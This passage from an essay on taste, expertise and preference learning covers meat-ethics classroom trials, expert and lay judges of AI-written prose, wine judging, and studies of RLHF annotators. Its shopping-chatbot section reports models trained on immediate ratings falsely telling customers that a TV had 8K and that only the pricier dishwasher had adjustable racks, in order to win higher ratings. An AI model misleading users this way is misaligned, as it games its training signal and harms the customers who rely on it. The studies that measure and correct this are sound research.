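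Cutting showed his slides without comment, so we can learn little about teaching from his result. In a trial of teaching, outside judges would first sort the works into better and worse, and researchers would then assign students to lessons at random. Afterwards the students would rate works not used in the lessons, saying how much they liked each one and how good they thought it was. If the lessons raised liking for the better works and lowered it for the worse ones, we would have some evidence that the students had learned to tell them apart. A rise in liking for all the works would be weaker evidence, since an enthusiastic teacher might produce it without teaching students the difference.

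### A lesson about meat

Some of the conduct that ethics teaching aims to change leaves a record that researchers can use. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They could also watch an 11-minute film that included footage from factory farms, and they discussed the argument in class for 50 minutes. The others had a similar lesson on charity, based on an article in which Peter Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life.

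The researchers disagreed about what would happen. Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after the lesson. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because his earlier research had suggested that even professional ethicists do not act on such arguments.

About a week later, 43% of students who had taken the lesson on meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had taken the lesson on charity. The film did not explain the whole difference, since the figures were 38% and 27% among students who had not watched any of it. Agreement also seems to have depended on which graduate teaching assistant led the discussion, ranging from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's.

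The questionnaire was anonymous, but the students knew that a professor would read their answers, so some may have said what they thought he wanted to hear. They had no such reason to change what they bought for lunch, because nobody had told them that the researchers would look at their purchases. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude most snacks and drinks, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% after the lesson on meat. It stayed at 52% after the lesson on charity.

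That is a reduction of about one meat purchase in eight, which is a lot for a single lesson. It came from many students eating somewhat less meat. The researchers found only one student whose receipts suggested they had become a vegetarian.

The trial had several weaknesses. Enrolment in the discussion groups was close to random for some students but haphazard for others. All the assistants who taught the lesson on meat were vegetarians. The researchers gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group only 10% of those who used it bought a meal without meat. But only a third of students used their vouchers, too few to rule out a small effect. The researchers had not registered in advance how they would analyse the receipts, because they had not expected to get them.

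### The follow-up

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) corrected some of these weaknesses in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a study of 730 students. All of them read Rachels and discussed his argument, and about half also watched the film in class. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians, and this time the researchers preregistered their main tests of the purchases.

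Among the students who answered both questionnaires, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the lesson to 54% after it. No comparison group answered the questionnaires, so this trial alone can't show that the lesson caused the change, but the result is close to that of the earlier trial, which had a comparison group.

The purchases give less certain evidence, because only 113 of the students had used their campus cards at restaurants with usable records. The researchers compared them with 226 students who had not taken the courses. The shares of purchases that included meat in the two trials were:

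| Group | All purchases, before | After | $4.99 or more, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: lesson on meat | 28% | 25% | 52% | 45% |
| 2020: lesson on charity | 28% | 29% | 52% | 52% |
| 2023: lesson on meat with film | 30% | 21% | 51% | 37% |
| 2023: lesson on meat without film | 30% | 25% | 50% | 47% |
| 2023: no lesson | 31% | 30% | 52% | 53% |

Among students who took the lesson on meat, meat fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases, and from 51% to 42% of purchases of at least $4.99. Those who saw the film seem to have cut back more, but each group had fewer than 60 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Among those who didn't see it, the drop was barely statistically significant for all purchases and not significant for the more expensive ones.

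Students reduced their purchases by similar amounts whether or not their assistant was vegetarian, so a vegetarian teacher was probably not essential. Classmates may have had more influence. At the end of the discussion, the assistant left the room and students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% pledged, but the share ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

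### How long the change lasts

The effect of education should last longer than that of a 24-hour pledge. The 2020 trial found no sign that the effect was fading, but its records covered most students for only a few weeks.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a trial in which the economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante followed 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles for an academic year. Half the classes spent about 55 minutes learning how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet can benefit health, while the others learned about economic inequality. The researchers tracked 49,289 lunches and dinners. Among students who had learned about meat, the share of meals containing it fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. Among the others, it stayed between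 65% and 67%.

The two groups differed before the lesson, so we should interpret the four-point change cautiously. A later paper by the same economists reported a reduction that lasted three years, so the effect may not fade.

Aristotle thought that even adults have to keep practising good habits, so he would not have been surprised if the effect of a single lesson about eating meat faded. One lesson gives students a reason to eat differently but little practice in doing so. Students who tried going without meat might get that practice, but they would be more likely to continue if they enjoyed the food.

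### Opinions and lunches

There is only weak evidence that the lesson changed students' lunches by changing their opinions. In the 2020 trial, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of purchases containing meat was only −0.13, where −1 would mean that opinion predicts purchases perfectly and 0 that it does not predict them at all. In the follow-up, students who called eating meat unethical bought it in 20% of their purchases, compared with 26% for the rest.

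A student could buy less meat for several reasons. Rachels might have corrected a false belief she held about how farms treat animals. She might already have thought factory farming was wrong but kept eating burgers out of weakness, until the lesson prompted her to make a plan. She might have come to care more about animals. Or she might have felt queasy about ham after watching the film. Of these, only caring more about animals is a change in what she values, and the queasiness may not involve any judgement.

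Schwitzgebel and colleagues consider most of these possibilities and suggest that argument, emotion and social pressure may all have played a part. Results from the follow-up suggest that different parts of a lesson may affect different outcomes. The film had no detectable effect on opinion. Of the students who saw it, 51% called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 56% of those who did not. But the film may have made students cut back more on meat.

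Neither of these trials measured whether students liked meat less. Two students who skip the burgers will have receipts that look the same, even if one doesn't miss them and the other craves them all afternoon. The student with the cravings may be more likely to go back to burgers by the end of the year, though the trials did not test this.

### People who study ethics for a living

Even if a single lesson can change what students eat, a career in ethics does not appear to make people behave better. Over several years, Eric Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on behaviours including giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, staying in touch with their mothers, littering, stealing library books and, for German professors in the 1930s, joining the Nazi party. The ethicists behaved no better overall, and their colleagues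 did not rate them as morally better.

In one especially clear case, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating it about as often. Years of exposure to the arguments had apparently changed their opinions but not what they ate.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries in 2019, with 417 professors. Ethicists again reported behaving no better than other academics on most issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists were both stricter in their opinions and more likely to say they lived up to them.

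This comparison is weaker evidence about teaching than the classroom trials, because the professors chose ethics instead of being randomly assigned to it. They may have differed from their colleagues before they studied it. If some chose the subject because they found it hard to behave well, studying it could have improved their behavior and still left it only average.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer two other ways to reconcile the results. One is that people may mostly behave as their peers do. A class discussion can change a student's idea of what her classmates find normal, but an ethicist's peers are other professors, whose habits do not change when she reads another article. The other is that the arguments change people only before their habits have settled, so professors did all their changing as undergraduates and further study adds little.

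Both explanations are plausible. If the arguments themselves changed the students, the effect of the teaching should last even after they move on to friends who eat more meat, but if they were mostly following their classmates, they might then return to their old habits.

### Whether the students improved

Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. That agreement let them treat a fall in meat purchases as an improvement, which the receipts alone could not show. If the same trial had used an article by a meat producers' association and a film of contented cows, and meat purchases had risen from 45% to 52%, the statistical evidence of an effect would have been just as strong.

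The philosophers' agreement is some evidence, though people who write about animals may have cared about them to begin with. We can also examine Rachels's argument directly. It combines a factual claim, that modern meat production causes a great deal of suffering, with a moral one, that our pleasure in the taste does not justify it. A student who had pictured cows grazing in meadows and now knows how factory farms work has corrected a mistake by almost anyone's standard. But if she already knew the facts and changed her mind only about the moral claim, she has improved only if that claim is true.

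It is easier to judge conduct by its effects. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if everyone in the United States ate 3% less meat, farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. If the suffering of those animals matters, a student who buys less meat does some good whatever her reasons. But the main results record only whether a purchase contained meat. Switching from beef to chicken doesn't change that measure, although producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens than cattle. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also used a finer scale that ranked red meat above poultry, because Californian students tend to see giving up red meat as a step towards vegetarianism. They acknowledged that it is unclear whether eating red meat is ethically worse than eating poultry.

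The students at Occidental College heard about the climate and their own health. If they ate less meat to stay healthy, and it worked, they did better by a standard they already accepted. That kind of improvement is the easiest to defend, but it is closer to the case of the man who learned about fluoride than to moral education.

Surprisingly, students who read Singer's article on charity were less inclined to say that they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who had taken the lesson on meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some may have resented the challenge to their way of life, and that the article may have given students a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. If Singer is right about luxuries, these students moved further from the truth, but if he asks too much of people,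 they may have understood his argument better than classmates who accepted it.

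## Comparisons of expert and lay judges

Taste may take years to train, but a course usually lasts a term. Researchers can avoid the wait by asking people who already have the training to judge the same works as people who don't. Hiding who made each work keeps both groups from simply repeating what critics have said about it. Several recent studies compare human writing with AI imitations, which have no reputation for judges to rely on.

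### Poems that are easy to like

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, tested people with no expertise in poetry. They used five poems by each of ten well-known poets, including Chaucer, Whitman and Sylvia Plath, and the first five imitations of each poet that ChatGPT-3.5 produced, regardless of quality. Readers who tried to tell the imitations from the real poems were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance.

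In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. People who knew nothing about who wrote the poems rated the AI's above the famous poets'. According to a press release from Nature Asia, people who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who wrote it.

Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI's poems because they are simpler than the human poems. They state their mood and theme plainly, so a reader with little time can enjoy them at once. The human poems reward study, but many readers mistook their difficulty for a machine's incoherence. When explaining their guesses, readers said more often of the human poems than of the AI's that something didn't make sense.

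The computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts this explanation but rejects the claim that the poems are indistinguishable. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he found hardly an original thought or phrase in the fifty imitations. One praises art as something "that helps us to cope and to cope". Another consists of lines ChatGPT copied from the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Most of the rest use four-line stanzas with the same few rhyme schemes, and a crude rule about stanzas and rhymes sorts about 88% of the collection correctly. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse, so readers could have told the two kinds apart if they had known what to look for.

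Davis calls it close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem in the collection is far better than its imitation. He adds that it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the imitation, which is cheerful and shallow. But the participants also rated the AI's poems higher for overall quality, so they weren't simply liking one thing while judging another to be good.

The experiment provides little evidence about expertise because about 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery found that the more experienced readers did no better, but there were few of them. The choice of poets may also have mattered. Davis suspects that these readers would have liked Longfellow or Robert Frost more than T. S. Eliot.

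Education doesn't guarantee better judgement either. Davis recalls an experiment from *Practical Criticism* (1929), in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Many praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and were unenthusiastic about a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height. George Orwell, who described the experiment in 1944, thought most of them would have revered the sonnet if they had seen Donne's name on it. If so, their education had taught them to admire Donne without teaching them to recognise his work, much as Bourdieu would have expected.

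### Twenty-eight writers and 516 general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same passages to trained and untrained readers. The trained readers were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts degree. The untrained readers were 516 general readers with college degrees, recruited online.

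The writers also supplied the human passages. Each passage was at most 450 words long and imitated one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages and a summary of what to write about. Readers then saw a human passage beside an AI passage, without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the imitated author's style. No writer judged their own work.

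The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which means giving a model further training on selected material. They trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage that the writers had to imitate. Altogether, the readers made 10,920 judgements:

| Comparison | Writers: odds ratio | Writers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
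|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured AI, and one below 1 means that they favoured the human writers. For example, when the writers judged quality after fine-tuning, they chose the AI passage 57.8% of the time. Its odds of winning were therefore 57.8 to 42.2, or 1.37, and the human passage's odds were 42.2 to 57.8, or 0.73. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.9, which the paper reports more exactly as 1.87.

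Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the writers' preference for human work over prompted AI as six- to eightfold. The writers chose the human passage as better written about 73% of the time, nearly three times as often as the AI passage. The six- to eightfold ratio makes the preference look larger than the percentages do because every win for one passage is also a loss for the other.

The writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did about the quality of prompted AI and human writing. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.41 for the writers and 0.08 for the general readers. If two people would agree on half of the pairs by chance, a kappa of 0.41 means that they agree on 70.5% of the pairs (50% plus 0.41 of the remaining 50%), and a kappa of 0.08 means that they agree on 54%.

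Training an AI on the writers' choices would discourage the prompted models' style, while training it on the general readers' choices would reinforce that style. On Coyne's evidence model, a developer who wants good prose should ask whichever group perceives quality better, but on the authority model, the general readers may have the stronger claim to decide.

The results after fine-tuning are evidence against the idea that the writers agreed mainly because they recognised the AI passages and voted against them. The detection program Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If recognising AI had been the main reason for their agreement, the writers should have agreed less about the fine-tuned passages, but they agreed more about quality, with a kappa of 0.67. They often agreed that the AI passage was better, and often that the human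 one was.

The higher a prompted passage scored as AI writing on Pangram, the less often the writers chose it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, they accounted for almost none. The general readers did not penalise passages that scored as AI writing in either condition.

The writers were imitating other people's voices in short passages, for $75 each, so the result doesn't show that AI beat them at literature. The researchers also used GPT-4o to fix grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned models' passages before anyone judged them. On the other hand, newer models have since replaced all three in the study, and the writers might not prefer human work to what the newer ones produce from a prompt.

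Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) appear to describe the same experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, with the same 28 writers but only 131 lay judges. They counted the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual judgements. By this count, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, and the AI passage in 62% after fine-tuning. The lay judges preferred the AI passage in 56% of pairs before fine-tuning and 69% after it.

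The 82.7% is not stronger evidence than the earlier 73%, because majority votes exaggerate a preference. If three judges each have an independent 73% chance of choosing the human passage, at least two of them will choose it 82% of the time. With the smaller lay panel, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant gap between experts and lay judges after fine-tuning, but the gap was clear with 516 general readers.

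### What the writers made of their choices

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers. Each had received 15 pairs of passages to review. In ten, another judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's.

Many were shaken. One was "pretty horrified" at failing to recognise AI writing. Another had felt confident about imitating Roxane Gay, a favourite author, and now doubted their own command of language. A third went back to their own work to look for something no machine could mimic. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe this as an erosion of aesthetic confidence, and in some cases a crisis of professional identity.

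The interviews may exaggerate the loss of confidence, since the AI had won every pair the writers received. Some writers also seem to have confused identifying a passage's author with judging its quality. A writer who took an AI passage for a colleague's may still have been right that it was the better of the two.

Several writers had praised these passages for qualities such as voice and imagery. After learning that AI could meet that standard, they looked for another, and said that the value of writing lies in the process or the human experience behind it. They may have discovered what they cared about all along. But Porter and Machery's participants show how much a belief about authorship can affect a judgement, and Hume would have wanted a true judge to guard against this kind of prejudice.

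One writer's second thoughts look more like a correction, because the writer realised they had looked mainly for readability and might have missed something more original. That would be a good reason to reread the passages even if a person had written both.

### What each kind of reader rewards

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also asked the judges to explain their choices. Lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences. The experts wrote more and usually pointed to particular lines. Two of them separately criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and two singled out the same image of a blue flowerpot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed.

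In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for such differences in five existing collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of the stories, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood varied. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, and noted which features were most useful for the prediction. They then grouped readers with similar results, without using information about who was an expert.

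The judges fell into two groups. For the first, mostly lay readers, the most useful features included sentence complexity, range of vocabulary and ease of reading. These readers seem to like elaborate prose as long as it is easy to follow. For the second, mostly critics and professional writers, the useful features included variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in mood. The stories the experts preferred were less cheerful on average, and their sentences followed less predictably from one another. Literature students were in both groups.

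Across the collections, a group of business students preferred AI in 58% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and two panels of experts in 13% and 2%. These differences may not reflect expertise, because the groups read different stories. The business students compared stories by a small AI model with stories by average writers, while the experts who chose AI 2% of the time compared AI stories with ones from *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues had lay readers and experts judge the same texts, but the five collections did not include such a comparison.

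This problem also affects the two reader profiles. If variety of theme distinguishes *New Yorker* stories from the AI's, it will help predict the choices of anyone who prefers *New Yorker* stories, even someone who never thinks about themes.

Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their results show that no single ranking represents everyone's preferences. But we would expect the same profiles if lay readers didn't notice a story's themes, because they couldn't give those themes any weight. We could test this by pointing out the themes to lay readers and seeing whether they change their ratings.

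### Trained palates

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings and found that, on average, people enjoyed expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. People with wine training did not show this pattern and, if anything, enjoyed the expensive wines more.

Training may help people taste what makes a wine worth its price. But people who study wine also learn what expensive wine tastes like, and may come to enjoy whatever the trade values most. People who already like expensive wine may also be more likely to take a course.

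The winemaker Robert Hodgson tested whether expert judges score the same wine consistently. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) reports four years of his tests, in which judges tasted 30 wines in a session, including three glasses from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges consistently put those three glasses in the same medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave them scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

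A judge who gives the same wine a bronze on one tasting and a gold on another has made a mistake, whatever makes a wine good. Judges this inconsistent can't reliably agree with one another either, so weak agreement between judges doesn't rule out real differences in quality that a judge could perceive.

The same test could show why the general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed so little. Researchers could give each reader the same pair of passages twice, a few weeks apart. If readers reversed their choices almost half the time, the kappa of 0.08 would mostly reflect guessing. If they nearly always repeated their choices, it would reflect lasting differences in taste. A developer could average out guesses by hiring more annotators, but averaging lasting differences would produce a model that suits few people especially well.

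### Perception or shared schooling

The 28 writers may have agreed because they perceived the same merits and flaws, or because similar teachers had taught them what to admire. All were between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States, and all but one had taken or were taking an MFA. Several mentioned such similarities in the interviews. One said that many students arrive at MFA programmes having read the same books, and another compared the uniform voice of AI to the uniformity that the programmes encourage.

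Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl on how the writing programmes' slogan changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. When two experts criticise a passage for explaining too much, they may have noticed a real flaw, or they may be applying a rule they learned in class. The increase in agreement after fine-tuning doesn't settle this, because a model can also learn a school's rules through fine-tuning.

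A high agreement score between experts can also be misleading. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers judged individual expressions in passages by people and by AI. Their agreement on whether an expression was novel was 0.78, which looks much better than 0.41. But the paper uses a version of kappa that always treats 50% as the chance level for a yes-or-no question, because ordinary kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare. Only about 7% of the ratings called an expression novel. If each writer had picked 7% of the expressions at random, the score would still have been about 0.74.

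To test whether trained judges perceive quality or just apply what they were taught, researchers could randomly assign beginners to two writing courses with the same amount of reading and practice. One course would teach students to cut explanation, and the other to value it. All the students would then judge the same unfamiliar passages without knowing who wrote them.

Suppose two students from the same course agree on 75% of the pairs. If students from different courses also agree on 75%, the doctrines made no difference, and both groups are probably responding to something practice helped them notice. If students from different courses agree on only 50%, the agreement within each course came from its doctrine. An intermediate figure, such as 65%, would suggest that both practice and doctrine contributed. The researchers would also need to test the students before the courses, in case they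 already agreed.

A cheaper version would compare existing experts from separate traditions, such as American MFA graduates and Japanese critics, on works that neither group knows. The results would be less conclusive because the groups would differ in more than their schooling and might have read many of the same famous novels.

It would be especially informative to follow the students in the course that praises explanation for several years. If they gradually tired of passages that explain too much, as the students in the experiment by Meskin and colleagues came to like Kinkade's paintings less, that would be good evidence that explaining too much is a real flaw, since their teachers had taught them to admire it.

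## Experiments on the people who rate AI outputs

Developers can seldom give annotators years of training, but they can change the question, the information shown with it, and whether annotators answer before or after seeing the results of the AI's advice. In most experiments on these changes, researchers chose tasks with a known right answer, such as driving a good route or buying a television with a particular feature. This let them check whether the ratings improved, which is much harder with fiction.

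### Two ways to read the same choice

An algorithm that learns from people's comparisons must assume how people make them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two such assumptions, called preference models. Suppose people watch pairs of short clips of a van driving to a destination. The partial return model assumes they tend to prefer the clip in which the van earns more points, while the regret model assumes they tend to prefer the clip with the better driving. A clip's regret is the amount by which the driving lowers the best total the van could have reached, so perfect driving has a regret of 0.

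Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two paths in a driving game. The van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. One path has the higher partial return, while the other has the lower regret.

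For example, suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. On path A it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin on the third. On path B it drives three moves towards the destination and finds no coin.

| | Points so far | Best possible from here | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 40 | 5 |
| Path B | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 | 0 |

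Path A is ahead by one point, so the logistic formula used in reward models predicts that people who go by points will choose it 73% of the time. Path B has 5 less regret, so the formula predicts that people who go by regret will choose B more than 99% of the time. If an annotator passes up a coin by choosing B and the algorithm assumes she went by points, it may infer that she dislikes coins.

In another example, from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while a second car escapes the wall with a scrape. The scrape loses points, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash. The researchers found that the regret model predicted people's choices better, and that an algorithm based on it learned better behaviour from those choices.

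### Changing the answers to fit the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wondered whether they could instead get people to answer in the way the algorithm assumes. They taught participants the rewards of the driving game, which also had costly brick roads and sheep that ended the game with a loss of 50. They then showed them pairs of paths and tried three interventions:

- They displayed each path's points or its regret beside it, without telling people to use the number.
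- They trained people to work out the points so far, or the best possible total, and to choose by it. People practised on other maps and received feedback.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage choice by points, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage choice by regret.

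The table gives the share of choices that matched a strict version of each rule, which always picks the path with more points or less regret. It includes a second training experiment, in which people learned a rule in the driving game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards.

| Intervention | Rule | People (intervention, control) | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
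| Displaying the number | Points | 64, 50 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 65, 50 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Points | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

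Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but developers could not do this in practice because calculating the numbers requires the reward function the algorithm is trying to learn. Training worked for both rules in the original game. The new question moved people towards choosing by points but had no clear effect on choosing by regret.

Training in regret also did not carry over to the space game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a hard calculation and then a second game. Those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in points, and thought they were worse at the calculation. The training may also have had little effect because the control group already chose by regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

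The training and question experiments were small. Each group's 400 to 500 choices came from nine or ten people, but the statistical tests treated every choice as independent. Choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the tests make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. A company that kept such annotators might see smaller effects.

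#### The same goal, expressed differently

None of these interventions tried to change what people wanted the van to do. Everyone learned the same rewards, and the goal was always to earn as many points as possible by the end of the game. A participant who switched from path B to path A after training did so because she had learned that the researchers wanted her to compare the points earned so far, not because she had come to value coins more.

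The choices of people trained to choose by points fitted the regret model worse than the control group's did. If the training had simply taught people the rewards better, it should have moved their choices closer to both rules.

The interventions therefore correct a mismatch between how annotators answer and how the algorithm interprets their answers. It is as if Jill, asked for her order, told the waiter what she usually enjoys most. Neither Jill's taste nor the participants' goal needed correcting. The researchers had defined success by writing the rewards.

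People will also follow a rule they only partly accept. Those trained to choose by points rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those trained in regret gave their rule 6.3. Consistent use of a guideline therefore doesn't show that annotators believe in it. A music company could ask the same people which song is more fun in the first ten seconds, or which they would rather still own in ten years, and get different answers without changing their taste.

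#### What the algorithm learned

Better agreement with a rule usually helped the algorithm learn a reward function that produced good driving, but not when people in the first training experiment learned to choose by points. Most of their pairs compared two paths of three moves each. If we add 2 points to every move, both paths gain 6 and the comparison stays the same, so the algorithm can't determine from these pairs whether a move loses 1 point or earns 1. If it learns that every move earns a point, the van can keep gaining points by never arriving.

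When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons between a path that reaches the destination early and one that keeps going, the algorithm learned good driving more often. Even annotators who followed their instructions perfectly would not have solved the problem, because they were not asked to make this comparison.

The effect of a new question can also be hard to predict. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked some people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would judge each path by where the van ended up, even when that was due to luck. The wording did not reliably do this, but it moved people's choices closer to the regret model, in which preferences depend on the quality of the decision and not on luck.

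### Rating advice after seeing the result

An annotator can understand the question and still rate an answer too early. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. The chatbot has the listings for three options. Options A and C have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing does not give the resolution. A chatbot trained on ratings from the end of the conversation told the simulated customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose B.

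Such ratings depend on what the customer expects. Suppose she values a suitable television at 1 and an unsuitable one at −1. If she thinks B has a 50% chance of having 8K, she expects buying it to be worth 0. If the chatbot persuades her that the chance is 95%, she expects it to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, although the television is the same. Training on her rating at that moment rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations.

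To correct the ratings, Liang and colleagues have a separate AI model simulate the purchase and its result, which the rater sees before giving a rating. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by making false promises. When the researchers replaced a large simulating model with the small chatbot's own model, the customers' average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

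The researchers scored benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying option C scored 1 and buying option A scored 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

In simulations, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for customer satisfaction and −0.71 for benefit to customers, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Training the same chatbot on ratings with hindsight instead lowered average satisfaction to 0.41 and raised average benefit to 0.18.

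#### What real shoppers thought

The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people, each given one shopping scenario. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
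|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating could not have told these chatbots apart. The ratings changed because buyers learned a fact about the product, like the man who learned that fluoride protects his teeth. The buyers still wanted the same thing, and they could see whether they had got it. But the researchers had chosen the 8K requirement for them, so the study did not test whether anyone was right to want it.

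These participants only tested the finished chatbots. All the ratings used in training came from an AI model acting as the customer. In a separate check with 30 people per scenario, this model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios. That agreement is encouraging, but the check covered only ten cases, all about shopping.

#### Where hindsight stops helping

Raters can correct only the mistakes that the result reveals. In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one did, so the customer bought it. Hindsight in this form reveals only whether the purchased product meets the requirement, so the customer would learn that the racks were adjustable but not that they had overpaid by $180. The researchers also tried giving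 raters full information about every product, which would expose this mistake.

The result must also arrive soon enough for the rater to see it. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings approach the ideal as raters see further ahead. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the reward at each step can vary by at most 1, then what the rater has not yet seen after 10 steps could still shift the comparison between two outcomes by about 3.1. After 50 steps, the possible shift is less than 0.05. A pupil may need years to find out whether a listening plan was worth following, whereas a buyer can check a television's resolution on the day it arrives.

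By then the pupil's taste may have changed too, so her approval may be no better evidence than Bob's once he believes the conspiracy theories. Hindsight works best when the AI can't change the standard the person uses to judge the result.

### Convincing wrong answers

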